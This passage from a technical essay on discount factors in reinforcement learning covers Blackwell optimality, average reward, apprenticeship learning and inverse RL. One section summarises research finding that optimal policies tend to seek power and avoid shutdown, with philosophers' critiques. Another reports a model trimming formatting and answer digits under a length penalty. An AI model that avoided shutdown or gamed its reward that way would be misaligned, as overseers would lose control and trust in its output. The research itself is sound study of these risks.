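which gives 5.45 at γ = 0.9 and 91.0 at γ = 0.99, as before. It ties with A at γ⁵ = 1/2, exactly where B does.

The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and at every γ at least one of them is optimal. The range from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same within each. The running example has one breakpoint, at γ = 0.871.

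Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an existing algorithm that finds all these intervals by solving a linear programme with γ left as a variable. The algorithm always finishes, but they know of no guarantee on how long it takes and no available implementation. A researcher is more likely to solve the problem at several values of γ and compare the policies. This can miss a short interval, like the one in which Y ranks above X.

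The argument assumes a finite problem with fixed transition probabilities. In a robust MDP, the probabilities are known only to lie within some set, and each policy is judged by its worst case. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example in which the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so the optimal action keeps changing. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the argument still holds for a common class of robust MDPs, in which each state-action pair has its own polytope of possible transition probabilities, independent of the others.

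### The limit as γ approaches 1

B's normalised counts are (γ⁵, 1 − γ⁵), which approach (1, 0) as γ approaches 1. In any trajectory, the share of the weights (1 − γ)γ^t that falls on a fixed stretch of steps likewise approaches 0, and the normalised counts approach the long-run average of each feature per step.

One-off effort therefore disappears from the normalised counts. A trajectory C that is like B, but with 50 effort steps instead of five, also has long-run averages of (1, 0). A person who judges by average reward is indifferent between B and C, even though C requires ten times the effort for the same result.

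The raw values of B and C still differ. With weights of 1 on output and −0.5 on effort, a trajectory with output 1 from the start has a value of 1/(1 − γ). As γ approaches 1, the amount by which B falls short of this value approaches 7.5, and the amount for C approaches 75. Average reward doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the 1/(1 − γ) term, which is the same for both.

Blackwell optimality takes the rest into account. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. This follows because the number of breakpoints is finite, so whatever is optimal just above the last one stays optimal up to 1. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward, but the reverse is not true. If B and C are the only options, both are average-optimal, but only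 B is Blackwell-optimal.

Several criteria lie between the two. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study a sequence of them called d-sensitive optimality. The first, with d = −1, compares long-run averages. The next, with d = 0, breaks ties by comparing the constant shortfall, such as 7.5 against 75. Two policies can still tie if each receives a single bonus of 1, one at step 0 and the other at step 3. Their discounted returns differ by 1 − γ³, which is positive for every γ below 1 but approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The criterion with d = 1 ranks the earlier bonus higher. A policy that meets the criterion for every d is Blackwell-optimal. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that in a problem with n states and whole-number rewards of size up to W, it is enough to check d up to a constant times √(n(1 + log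 W)).

### How close to 1 is close enough

A designer who wants a Blackwell-optimal policy could solve the discounted problem at a γ above the last breakpoint, but this requires some idea of where that breakpoint lies.

Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that the threshold is easy to misstate. In one of their examples, the first action gives an immediate reward of 1, the second is worth 6γ − 8γ², and the third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal up to γ = 1/4 and again from γ = 1/2 onward, while the second is better in between. At γ = 3/4 the third action ties with the first, so an algorithm run at that value could return a policy that is optimal there but not Blackwell-optimal. They therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which in this example is 3/4 rather than 1/2.

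They also prove the first general upper bound on this threshold, for problems with rational rewards and probabilities. They treat the last breakpoint as a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients that also has a root at γ = 1. Any two distinct roots of such a polynomial are separated by a minimum distance that depends on its degree and coefficients.

The guarantee is very loose. The running example has six states, and with free effort its rewards are multiples of a half. For this problem, the formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only if γ is at least 1 − 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰³, while the true threshold is 0.871.

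Allamigeon and colleagues improve on this by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which gives polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. In the running example, doubling the rewards makes them whole numbers, and the coefficients are then at most 140 in absolute value. By Cauchy's bound, the interest rate ρ at the last breakpoint is at least 1/141, so any γ above 0.993 is past that breakpoint. The effective horizon at this bound is 142 steps, compared with eight at the true threshold.

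Some problems do require a γ extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues use a chain of states to show that their bounds on the size of the polynomials are nearly tight. In one version, written in terms of rewards, an agent can either wait, for a reward of 0, or start an attempt, for a reward of −3. The attempt must pass five stages in a row, each with probability 1/10, and a failure at any stage sends the agent back to the start. Success gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. An attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 100,000, so it is worth making only if the discounted reward from success exceeds 300,000. This problem has six states, and its breakpoint is at about γ = 1 − 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, an effective horizon of 300,000 steps.

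According to earlier results that Allamigeon and colleagues cite, the effective horizon at the Blackwell threshold can grow as fast as 2^(n/3) with the number of states n, which is about a million steps for 60 states. They also note that the number of samples some learning methods need grows with the cube of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Increasing the horizon from 100 steps (γ = 0.99) to 300,000 would then multiply the data needed by 27 billion.

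These are worst cases, and many tasks are probably much easier. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) observes that raising γ towards 1 works particularly well when action gaps are large, meaning the best action in a state is clearly better than the next best. But a designer who does not know the reward cannot measure these gaps in advance, and a γ that is high enough for one set of weights may be too low for another.

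### Which policies are optimal for most rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses discounted visit distributions, which are feature counts with one feature per state, to study which behaviour would be optimal for most possible rewards when the reward is unknown. An action that leads to a wider range of visit distributions can be optimal for more rewards.

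An agent stands before two doors. The left door opens into a room where the agent stays forever. The right door leads through a corridor of two states to a choice between two such rooms. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, going left is optimal when the left room's reward exceeds a weighted average of the corridor's rewards, with total weight 1 − γ², and the reward of the better right-hand room, with weight γ². The probability of this is 1/2 − γ²/6, which falls from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 1/3 at γ = 1 because only a patient agent benefits much from the extra choice. With 99 rooms on the right, the probability is 10% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 1.

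Turner and colleagues take a reward function, consider every way of rearranging its values among the states, and count how many arrangements favour each action. A result holds for "most" rewards if, for every starting function, at least as many arrangements support it as oppose it. This definition does not assume any particular distribution of rewards.

They prove that, for any γ, an action tends to be optimal in this sense if its visit distributions include a relabelled copy of those available through the alternative, and if certain conditions hold on which states the agent can reach. The copy must match exactly, including the timing of each visit, and they call this condition hard to satisfy. The two doors do not satisfy it because the right-hand rooms are further away.

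Their broader theorem concerns average-optimal policies, which maximise average reward. Average reward depends only on the long-run distribution over states, so the length of the corridor doesn't matter. These policies tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, provided that the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and the sets do not overlap with each other or with the remaining relevant outcomes. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown if it is a single state that the agent cannot leave and other permanent outcomes are available. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most rewards make it average-optimal not to run straight into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

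The paper conjectures that optimal policies tend to seek power near γ = 1, but leaves the link between average-optimal behaviour and optimal behaviour at γ just below 1 to future work. In the two-door example, suppose every state has reward 1 except for one state with reward 0. If the zero is in the left room, going right is better. If it is in either corridor state, going left is better at every γ below 1, because the agent avoids a single step without reward. All other placements are ties. Two placements therefore favour left and one favours right, however close γ is to 1. Under average reward the corridor does not count, and the only placement that is not a tie favours right. The tendency to seek power at γ just below 1 can therefore fail for rewards with many ties, although it holds in the example with random rewards.

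Turner and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observed problems, while trained systems are rarely optimal and often observe only part of their environment. Counting arrangements also weights them all equally, although designers try to choose good rewards. Equal weighting matters particularly for learned rewards, which depend on human data. With only a few features, a linear reward usually cannot express most of the rearrangements.

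Philosophers have questioned how much the results imply about the danger from AI systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that theorems of this kind do not establish the third claim. Money would help him with many of his goals, he notes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that the theorems rest on substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces, and argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

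### The case for average reward

If rankings depend on γ and the task doesn't determine its value, one option is not to discount. For tasks that end, this means setting γ = 1 and comparing total reward, which is 7/6 for X and 5/6 for Y. For tasks that continue indefinitely, the usual alternative is to compare average reward per step.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues for average reward in continuing tasks with function approximation, where the agent must choose from a limited family of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent. If the agent could choose any policy, some policy would be optimal from every state, but within a limited family one policy may be better from some states and another from others, so the best policy depends on how much weight each state gets. The paper concludes that the best representable policy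 is not well defined under discounting, and that raising γ towards 1 does not solve the problem.

If each policy's start state is drawn from its own long-run distribution, γ does not affect how the policies rank. A policy's expected reward is then the same number g at every step, so its discounted value is g/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, so they rank by average reward. Likewise, if recordings of a policy begin at typical moments of its long-run behaviour, its normalised feature counts are the same at every γ. Discounting can change them only if the recordings begin at an unusual point, such as the first day of an investment.

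This argument has good replies. In many tasks the start distribution is part of the problem, so the expected discounted value from that distribution is a well-defined objective, even for a limited family of policies. If γ represents a real chance of closure, as for the widget shop, average reward over an infinite future is the wrong objective. Average reward is also unaffected by anything that happens in a finite time, so 50 steps of effort count the same as five.

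Average reward is also harder to optimise. Suppose the agent in the running example invests with probability p at each step in the start state. Its long-run average output is 0.5 at p = 0 but jumps to 1 for any positive p. The discounted value changes continuously with p. At γ = 0.99, it rises only from 50 to 50.4 as p goes from 0 to 0.0001. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the jumps in average reward can make gradient-based methods inefficient, and that many learning algorithms for average reward rely on assumptions about the problem that are hard to check.

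Even so, if γ is only an aid to computation, average reward or Blackwell optimality is probably closer to what the designer wants.

### Discounting and the length of a model's answers

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, a longer trajectory can help it reach the right answer, but every extra token (a word or part of a word) takes time and computing power. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses γ to control this trade-off. A correct answer after K reasoning tokens gets a reward of γ^K, and an incorrect one gets zero.

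Suppose one policy is right 65% of the time using 500 reasoning tokens, and another is right 60% of the time using 300. Their discounted expected rewards are equal when 0.65γ⁵⁰⁰ = 0.60γ³⁰⁰, at γ ≈ 0.9996. Below that value, the shorter, less accurate policy ranks higher. At γ = 0.999, for example, it scores 0.444 and the longer one scores 0.394. If both were right 65% of the time, the shorter one would rank higher at every γ below 1.

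Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy in this setting maximises accuracy and, among the most accurate policies, minimises the average length of successful answers. For γ near 1, the expected reward is approximately p(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)), where p is the probability of success and L is the average number of steps to success. The effect of L shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so in the limit length affects the ranking only between policies with equal accuracy.

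To test this, they trained four models (Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4) on maths problems with and without discounting. They discounted only the reward for correctness, counting only reasoning tokens, and left a separate reward for correct formatting unchanged. They also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Where shorter answers would have meant less training data, they adjusted the number of answers per problem so that both versions processed a similar number of tokens.

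For each model and dataset, they compared several discount factors. They selected the one with the shortest answers among those that at least matched the undiscounted version's accuracy in training. The first two datasets are GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and MATH, which is harder. The results are averages over three training runs, each evaluated ten times.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
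|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

Answers became 13% to 22% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. On four harder test sets, answers became 33% to 43% shorter for Phi-4 and 14% to 22% shorter for Qwen2.5 14B. Accuracy rose in six of these eight comparisons and fell slightly in the other two. The largest gains, about ten percentage points, were on the AMC 2023 competition. It has few problems, so these gains are weaker evidence than the consistent reduction in length.

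The selection rule excludes any γ that lowers training accuracy, so these results show that a suitable discount factor exists for each model and dataset, but not that discounting is harmless in general. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, smaller values of γ made answers shorter but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. The theoretical bound on the threshold has little practical use here because every possible sequence of tokens is a separate state. Ayoub and colleagues instead suggest a bisection search, lowering γ until training accuracy begins to fall.

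The discount's effect also depends on which steps it applies to. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the entire response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out the formatting tags that the automatic checker needed, or shortened its final answer by dropping zeros from long numbers.

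## Estimating an expert's feature counts and matching them

A learner does not know the expert's feature counts μ_E and has to estimate them from recorded demonstrations. With m demonstrations, the usual estimate is the average of their discounted sums:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here s_t⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of demonstration i. The estimate has sampling error because it uses only m of the trajectories the expert might produce, and this error shrinks as m grows. It also has truncation error because every recording stops after a finite number of steps. More recordings of the same length do not reduce truncation error.

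### How many demonstrations are enough

Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number is sufficient:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε is the largest acceptable gap in value between learner and expert, and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding that gap.

The proof starts from the normalised counts, which lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent values in this range differs from its expected value by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). With k features, the probability that at least one average differs by more than τ is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m). The proof allows half of ε for sampling error and half for the matching algorithm. The Euclidean distance between μ̂_E and μ_E is at most ε/2 if each raw count is within ε/(2√k) of its expected value, which means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k) for the normalised counts. Setting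 this bound on the probability equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For k = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 1.2 million demonstrations at γ = 0.9 and 120 million at γ = 0.99. But an error of 0.1 is 1% of the largest possible count at γ = 0.9 and only 0.1% at γ = 0.99, so the second target is ten times stricter. If η = ε(1 − γ) is the error as a share of the largest count, the condition becomes

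m ≥ (2k/η²) · log(2k/δ),

and γ drops out. A 1% error requires 1.2 million demonstrations at any discount factor, and a 10% error requires about 12,000.

Demonstrations still have to be longer at a higher γ. If each is just long enough to keep the truncation error below 1% of the largest count, 12,000 demonstrations contain about 530,000 steps at γ = 0.9 and 5.5 million at γ = 0.99.

These numbers of demonstrations are sufficient but often far more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the counts and not how much they vary. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If its value is drawn once at the start and kept for the whole trajectory, the normalised count has a standard deviation of 0.5 at every γ, and 2,500 demonstrations reduce the standard error to 0.01. If its value is instead drawn independently at each step, each trajectory averages over many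 draws. The standard deviation is then 0.115 at γ = 0.9 and 0.035 at γ = 0.99, so the same standard error takes about 130 and 13 demonstrations respectively. At a fixed relative error, a higher γ can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed, although each one has to be longer.

Zahavy and colleagues note that stopping demonstrations at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step, avoids truncation error. But a demonstration can then last arbitrarily long, so the undiscounted sums have no upper limit and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly.

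A task that ends needs different treatment from a recording that was cut short. Gleave and Toyer recommend treating the trajectory of a task that ends as continuing forever in a final state with its own reward. If the task ends at step 50, a feature that marks this final state has a count of γ⁵⁰/(1 − γ), or 60.5 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. Many implementations leave the final state out, which fixes its reward at zero. If the learned reward is positive everywhere else, this biases the learner towards long episodes, whatever the demonstrations contain. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, a constant reward for every step before the fall is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour.

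The bound also assumes that the demonstrations are a fair sample of what the expert does. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) studies an agent that crosses an 8-by-8 grid where 20% of moves go in a random direction. The expert's policy enters an unsafe region within 64 steps with probability 24.6%. All 10,000 demonstrations given to the learner reached the goal without entering that region, whereas a fair sample would have contained about 2,460 that entered it. The learned reward did not distinguish unsafe cells from ordinary ones, and the resulting policy entered the region with probability 82.6%.

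More demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped. Zhou and Li instead used a program that calculates each candidate policy's probability of entering the region. If the probability exceeds a set limit, the program supplies trajectories that enter the region, and the learner moves its feature counts away from those of the trajectories. With a limit of 20%, the final policy had a 19.0% probability of entering the region.

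### From matching counts to matching value

Suppose a learner finds a policy π whose counts are within a Euclidean distance ε of the expert's. For any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the difference in value satisfies

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε,

where ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean length of x. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second uses the fact that the Euclidean length of w is never more than the sum of its absolute values. The learner therefore does nearly as well as the expert without knowing which of these weights the expert has.

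The guarantee weakens if the true reward is not exactly linear in the features. If the best linear reward is off by at most r in any state, each policy's value changes by at most r/(1 − γ), so the gap between learner and expert can grow by up to twice that. For r = 0.01, the gap can grow by up to 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99, which is 2% of the largest possible value in both cases.

### The apprenticeship algorithm

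Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights w, with Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w · φ, add it and its feature counts to the list, and return to step 2.

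Step 2 is a quadratic programme, the same one that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points by the widest gap. One group contains only the expert's counts, and the other contains the counts of the listed policies. Until the algorithm finds a match, the margin t is the distance from the expert's counts to the nearest mixture of the listed policies' counts.

In the running example at γ = 0.9, an expert who invests with probability 1/11 at each step in the start state has counts of (5.45, 2.05) for output and effort. If the list starts with the policy that always stays, whose counts are (5, 0), the difference is (0.45, 2.05). This has length 2.10, so step 2 gives w = (0.22, 0.98). The best policy for this reward invests at once and has counts of (5.90, 4.10). An equal mixture of the two policies has exactly the expert's counts, so t falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

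The algorithm has matched the expert's feature counts using a reward with a higher weight on effort than on output, but this expert's behaviour is optimal only for weights that make staying and investing equally good, such as 1 on output and −0.22 on effort. The value guarantee still holds because it depends only on how closely the feature counts match.

When the algorithm stops, the list contains, for every allowed w, at least one policy whose value is no more than ε below the expert's. A designer can choose a policy by testing at most k + 1 of them by hand. Alternatively, a second quadratic programme finds the mixture of policies whose feature counts are closest to the expert's.

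The projection version avoids the quadratic programme by tracking a single point, the counts of the current mixture. It sets w to the expert's counts minus that point and computes an optimal policy for this reward. It then moves to the point closest to the expert's counts on the line between the current mixture's counts and the new policy's counts.

The triangle formed by the current mixture, the expert and the new policy shows why this converges. The new policy is optimal for a reward that points from the mixture towards the expert, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the expert, and the angle at the expert is at least 90 degrees. If the expert is at distance a from the mixture and b from the new policy, the closest point on the line through the mixture and the new policy is at most ab/√(a² + b²) from the expert. Each iteration therefore multiplies the distance by at most b/√(a²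 + b²). Since b is at most √k/(1 − γ), and a is more than ε until the algorithm stops, this factor is always below 1.

Abbeel and Ng conclude that both versions stop after a number of iterations of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

The bound on the number of iterations again depends on γ only through the relative error ε(1 − γ). For ten features, the argument above gives at most about 6,900 iterations for a relative error of 10% and 1.15 million for 1%. But each iteration requires solving an MDP, which usually takes longer at a higher γ.

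The argument assumes that some mixture of policies can produce the expert's feature counts. The estimated counts may be ones that no mixture can match, and for that case Abbeel and Ng prove convergence to a small region around the estimate.

### The 2004 experiments

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions with one feature each and gave each region a positive reward with probability 0.1. They set γ = 0.99, which makes the effective horizon comparable to the width of the grid. When the algorithm was given the expert's exact counts, both versions came close to matching them within 30 iterations, and the projection version was slightly faster.

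The researchers then estimated the counts from sampled demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three ways of copying actions. One copied the expert's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either the expert's most common action or a random choice with the expert's frequencies. The apprenticeship algorithm approached the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations, although with 64 features and δ = 0.05 the theoretical bound requires about 100,000 even for a 10% error. The first copying method needed far more demonstrations than the algorithm, and the other two never reached the expert's performance because good behaviour varies within a region.

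In the driving simulator, one author demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. After 30 iterations, the researchers chose a policy for each style by inspection. They had no true reward to score the policies against, so they reported the feature counts.

| Style | Feature | Demonstration | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% |
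| Hit as many cars as possible | Collision | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Hit as many cars as possible | Middle lane | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | Off the road, right | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | Off the road, right | 70.6% | 73.3% |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | Middle lane | 100% | 100% |

The learned policies reproduced the driving style each time, although some counts were far from the demonstrated values, such as the time the most aggressive driver spent in the middle lane. The percentages for the demonstrations are all whole multiples of 1/1,200, and each recording has 1,200 steps, so they are probably plain averages over time rather than discounted sums. For steady driving, this choice makes little difference to the expected counts, and averaging uses the whole recording. Discounting at γ = 0.99 would put nearly all the weight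 on the first minute.

### Faster matching

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy et al.) restates the task as finding the point x in the polytope of achievable counts that minimises ½‖x − μ̂_E‖². The Frank–Wolfe method (1956) replaces the objective with a linear approximation at the current point, finds the corner of the polytope that minimises the approximation, and moves towards that corner. Finding that corner here means solving an MDP with reward weights μ̂_E − x. The projection version of the apprenticeship algorithm follows these same steps, so known results for Frank–Wolfe apply to it and remove the logarithmic factor from its iteration bound.

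In plain Frank–Wolfe, a poor policy that enters the mixture early loses weight only gradually, as the method adds others. Zahavy and colleagues use "away steps", which take weight off a poor policy directly, so that the number of iterations grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². How fast the error falls also depends on the shape of the polytope, and they leave open how to bound this dependence using the properties of the MDP. On a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulation, with ten runs of each method, the version with away steps came closer to the expert. The trajectories had 50 steps on the grid and 40 in the driving simulation, which cover 99% of the discount weight only if γ is at most about 0.91 and 0.89, respectively.

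Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses weights and the other chooses a policy. Their bound grows with log(k) instead of k. They restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that sum to 1, which suits a designer who knows that every feature is desirable. A learner may then outperform the expert under every allowed reward by achieving higher counts of all the features, whereas exact matching would also copy the expert's mistakes.

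Solving an MDP in every iteration is still the most computationally demanding step. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes it as quite demanding for large problems and proposes optimising the policy directly. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach with successor features. At each update, the method sets the reward weights to the expert's counts minus those of the learner's current policy, then takes one gradient step to improve the policy under that reward. This is gradient descent on the squared distance between the two sets of counts.

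Jain and colleagues compute the expert's counts as a discounted sum over the demonstration. They find that estimating the learner's counts the same way is too noisy when γ is near 1, so they use temporal-difference learning instead. They also learn the features during training, and the best ones come from a network that predicts the next state. Since these features describe only states, a demonstration does not need to record the expert's actions.

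In tests on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration and ten training runs per task, the method's mean normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors'. Two of these, behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, also had access to the expert's actions. With a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, the method did almost as well as before, while the adversarial methods did considerably worse. The demonstrations came from a trained agent, so the tests provide little evidence about learning from human experts. The value guarantee holds only if the learned features can express the expert's reward, which the researchers expect but cannot ensure.

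All these methods need a simulator, a model or direct access to the environment to compute the counts of new policies. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) examine what a learner can achieve from recordings alone. They class Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as value-based, meaning that it is designed to match the expert's return rather than each action. Matching the return can be much easier if, for example, the expert chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. They prove that being able to represent the expert's value function is not enough for efficient learning from recordings, but is enough if the learner can also ask the expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches. Their results are for undiscounted tasks of fixed length.

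### Choosing among the policies that match

Many policies can match the expert's feature counts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* resolves this ambiguity by using the most random distribution over trajectories that matches those counts. When actions have deterministic outcomes, each trajectory then has a probability proportional to exp(w · f), where f is its vector of feature counts and w is the vector of reward weights.

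Ziebart and colleagues applied feature matching to over 100,000 miles of GPS data from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with features such as road type and number of lanes. They added up the features over each route without discounting, which is possible because a taxi trip ends. A route with ten motorway segments followed by ten side-street segments has undiscounted counts of 10 and 10, and driving the segments in the opposite order would not change them. With γ = 0.9 per segment, the counts are 6.51 for motorway and 2.27 for side streets, and the opposite order swaps them. Discounting would therefore make a driver's dislike of side streets depend on when they occur in the trip, which seems wrong for choosing a route.

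Maximum causal entropy IRL extends the method to uncertain outcomes and, in Gleave and Toyer's presentation, to discounting. It looks for the policy with the most random choice of actions, subject to the constraint that its discounted counts equal the expert's. The entropy of the choice at step t, a measure of its randomness, has weight γ^t in the total. The constraint has one Lagrange multiplier per feature, and these multipliers act as the reward weights w. The resulting policy satisfies

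Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γE[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The equations resemble those for an ordinary optimal policy, except that a smoothed maximum over actions replaces the exact maximum. Better actions are more likely, but every action has a nonzero probability, so the model can treat an expert's occasional mistakes as random.

To learn the weights, the algorithm computes the policy for the current w and then makes the update

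w ← w + α(μ̂_E − μ(π)),

where α is a step size. If the expert's effort count is 2.05 and the policy's is 4.10, the weight on effort falls by 2.05α. The updates stop when the counts match. Because raw counts scale with 1/(1 − γ), the same normalised gap produces a step ten times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9, unless the designer adjusts α.

At γ = 1, the same update also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. At lower discount factors, it maximises a "discounted likelihood", which raises the probability of the action at step t to the power γ^t. At step 50, this exponent is 0.605 for γ = 0.99 and 0.005 for γ = 0.9, so with γ = 0.9 the expert's actions after step 50 have almost no influence on the weights.

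"Causal" means that the agent chooses its actions before it knows their outcomes. The simpler formula based on exp(w · f) can fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can reach a goal in two steps by a safe route, or try a shortcut that reaches it in one step with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends in disaster. The goal is worth 10 and disaster −100. At γ = 0.9, the safe route has a discounted return of 8.1, and the shortcut returns either 9 or −90. If each trajectory is weighted by the probability of its outcomes multiplied by the exponential of its return, successful shortcuts make up 55% of the predicted behaviour. No policy can achieve this, because the shortcut succeeds only half the time. The causal version compares the expected returns of the two routes, 8.1 and −40.5, so it almost always predicts the safe one.

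### Matching occupancy measures

Two policies with the same occupancy measure at a given γ have the same feature counts at that γ, whatever state-action features are chosen. Generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016) aims for this stronger match without a list of features. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that the classifier classifies as the expert's. In theory, training ends when the two distributions are identical, but Jain and colleagues note that it is often unstable in practice. Discounting can also be inconsistent. Gleave and Toyer show that in adversarial IRL, a related method, the policy maximises a discounted sum but the classifier's training objective is undiscounted, so the classifier gives late steps as much weight as early ones. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a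 survey, points out that matching only states is weaker than matching state-action pairs. If two agents start at random points on a circular track and drive in opposite directions, they visit every state equally often at every discount factor.

### The guarantee holds at one discount factor

The value guarantees for discounted counts apply only at the γ used for matching. The trajectories X and Y from the previous section have the same discounted count at γ = 0.5, so a learner that matches counts at this value could produce Y after watching X. Its error at γ = 0.5 would be zero for every reward on that feature, but at γ = 0.9, Y is worth 0.23 less than X.

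In longer trajectories, feature counts that match at one discount factor can differ almost as much as possible at another. Suppose one trajectory has a feature value of 0 for the first six steps and 1 from the eighth step onwards, while another has 1 first and 0 later. With suitable intermediate values at the seventh step, their counts are equal at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, their normalised counts differ by 0.87 out of a possible 1. Similarly, trajectories whose counts match at γ = 0.99 can have normalised counts that differ by more than 0.99 at γ = 0.9.

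The fair mixture that the apprenticeship algorithm found in the running example has the same weakness, since its counts match the expert's at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. In this case, converting the mixture into its equivalent stationary policy fixes the problem, because that policy is the expert's own and so its counts match at every γ.

More generally, if the expert and the learner both follow stationary policies and have equal occupancy measures at one γ between 0 and 1, their feature counts are equal at every γ in that range. This is because the occupancy measure determines the probability of each action in every state the policies reach, and so determines all later behaviour. Equal counts on a few features at one γ do not guarantee equal counts at another, because very different behaviour can produce the same totals.

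A learner could also match the counts at several discount factors at once. X and Y last three steps and tie at two positive values of γ. If they also tied at a third, they would be identical at every step, because the difference between their counts is a polynomial in γ of degree at most two, which has at most two roots unless it is zero everywhere. Longer trajectories require more discount factors to guarantee this, and with noisy estimates even many close matches may leave large differences at individual steps. Planning also becomes harder, because the best policy for a sum of rewards with different discount factors may depend on the time step, and ordinary value iteration finds only policies that don't depend on it.

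## What a choice between trajectories reveals about the reward weights

A person who values trajectories by w · μ and chooses B over A reveals that w · μ_B is at least as large as w · μ_A, or

w · (μ_B − μ_A) ≥ 0.

The weights that satisfy this inequality are consistent with the choice, and they form a half-space. Its boundary passes through the origin perpendicular to μ_B − μ_A, and the half-space lies on the side that μ_B − μ_A points toward. With two features, the boundary is a line. The difference μ_B − μ_A depends on γ, so the boundary rotates as γ changes.

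### One choice between A and B

In the running example, the normalised difference between B's counts and A's is (γ⁵ − 0.5, 1 − γ⁵). If output has weight 1 and effort has weight −c, a choice of B implies

c ≤ (γ⁵ − 0.5)/(1 − γ⁵).

| Assumed γ | Normalised difference (output, effort) | Implied cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (−0.172, 0.672) | c ≤ −0.26 |
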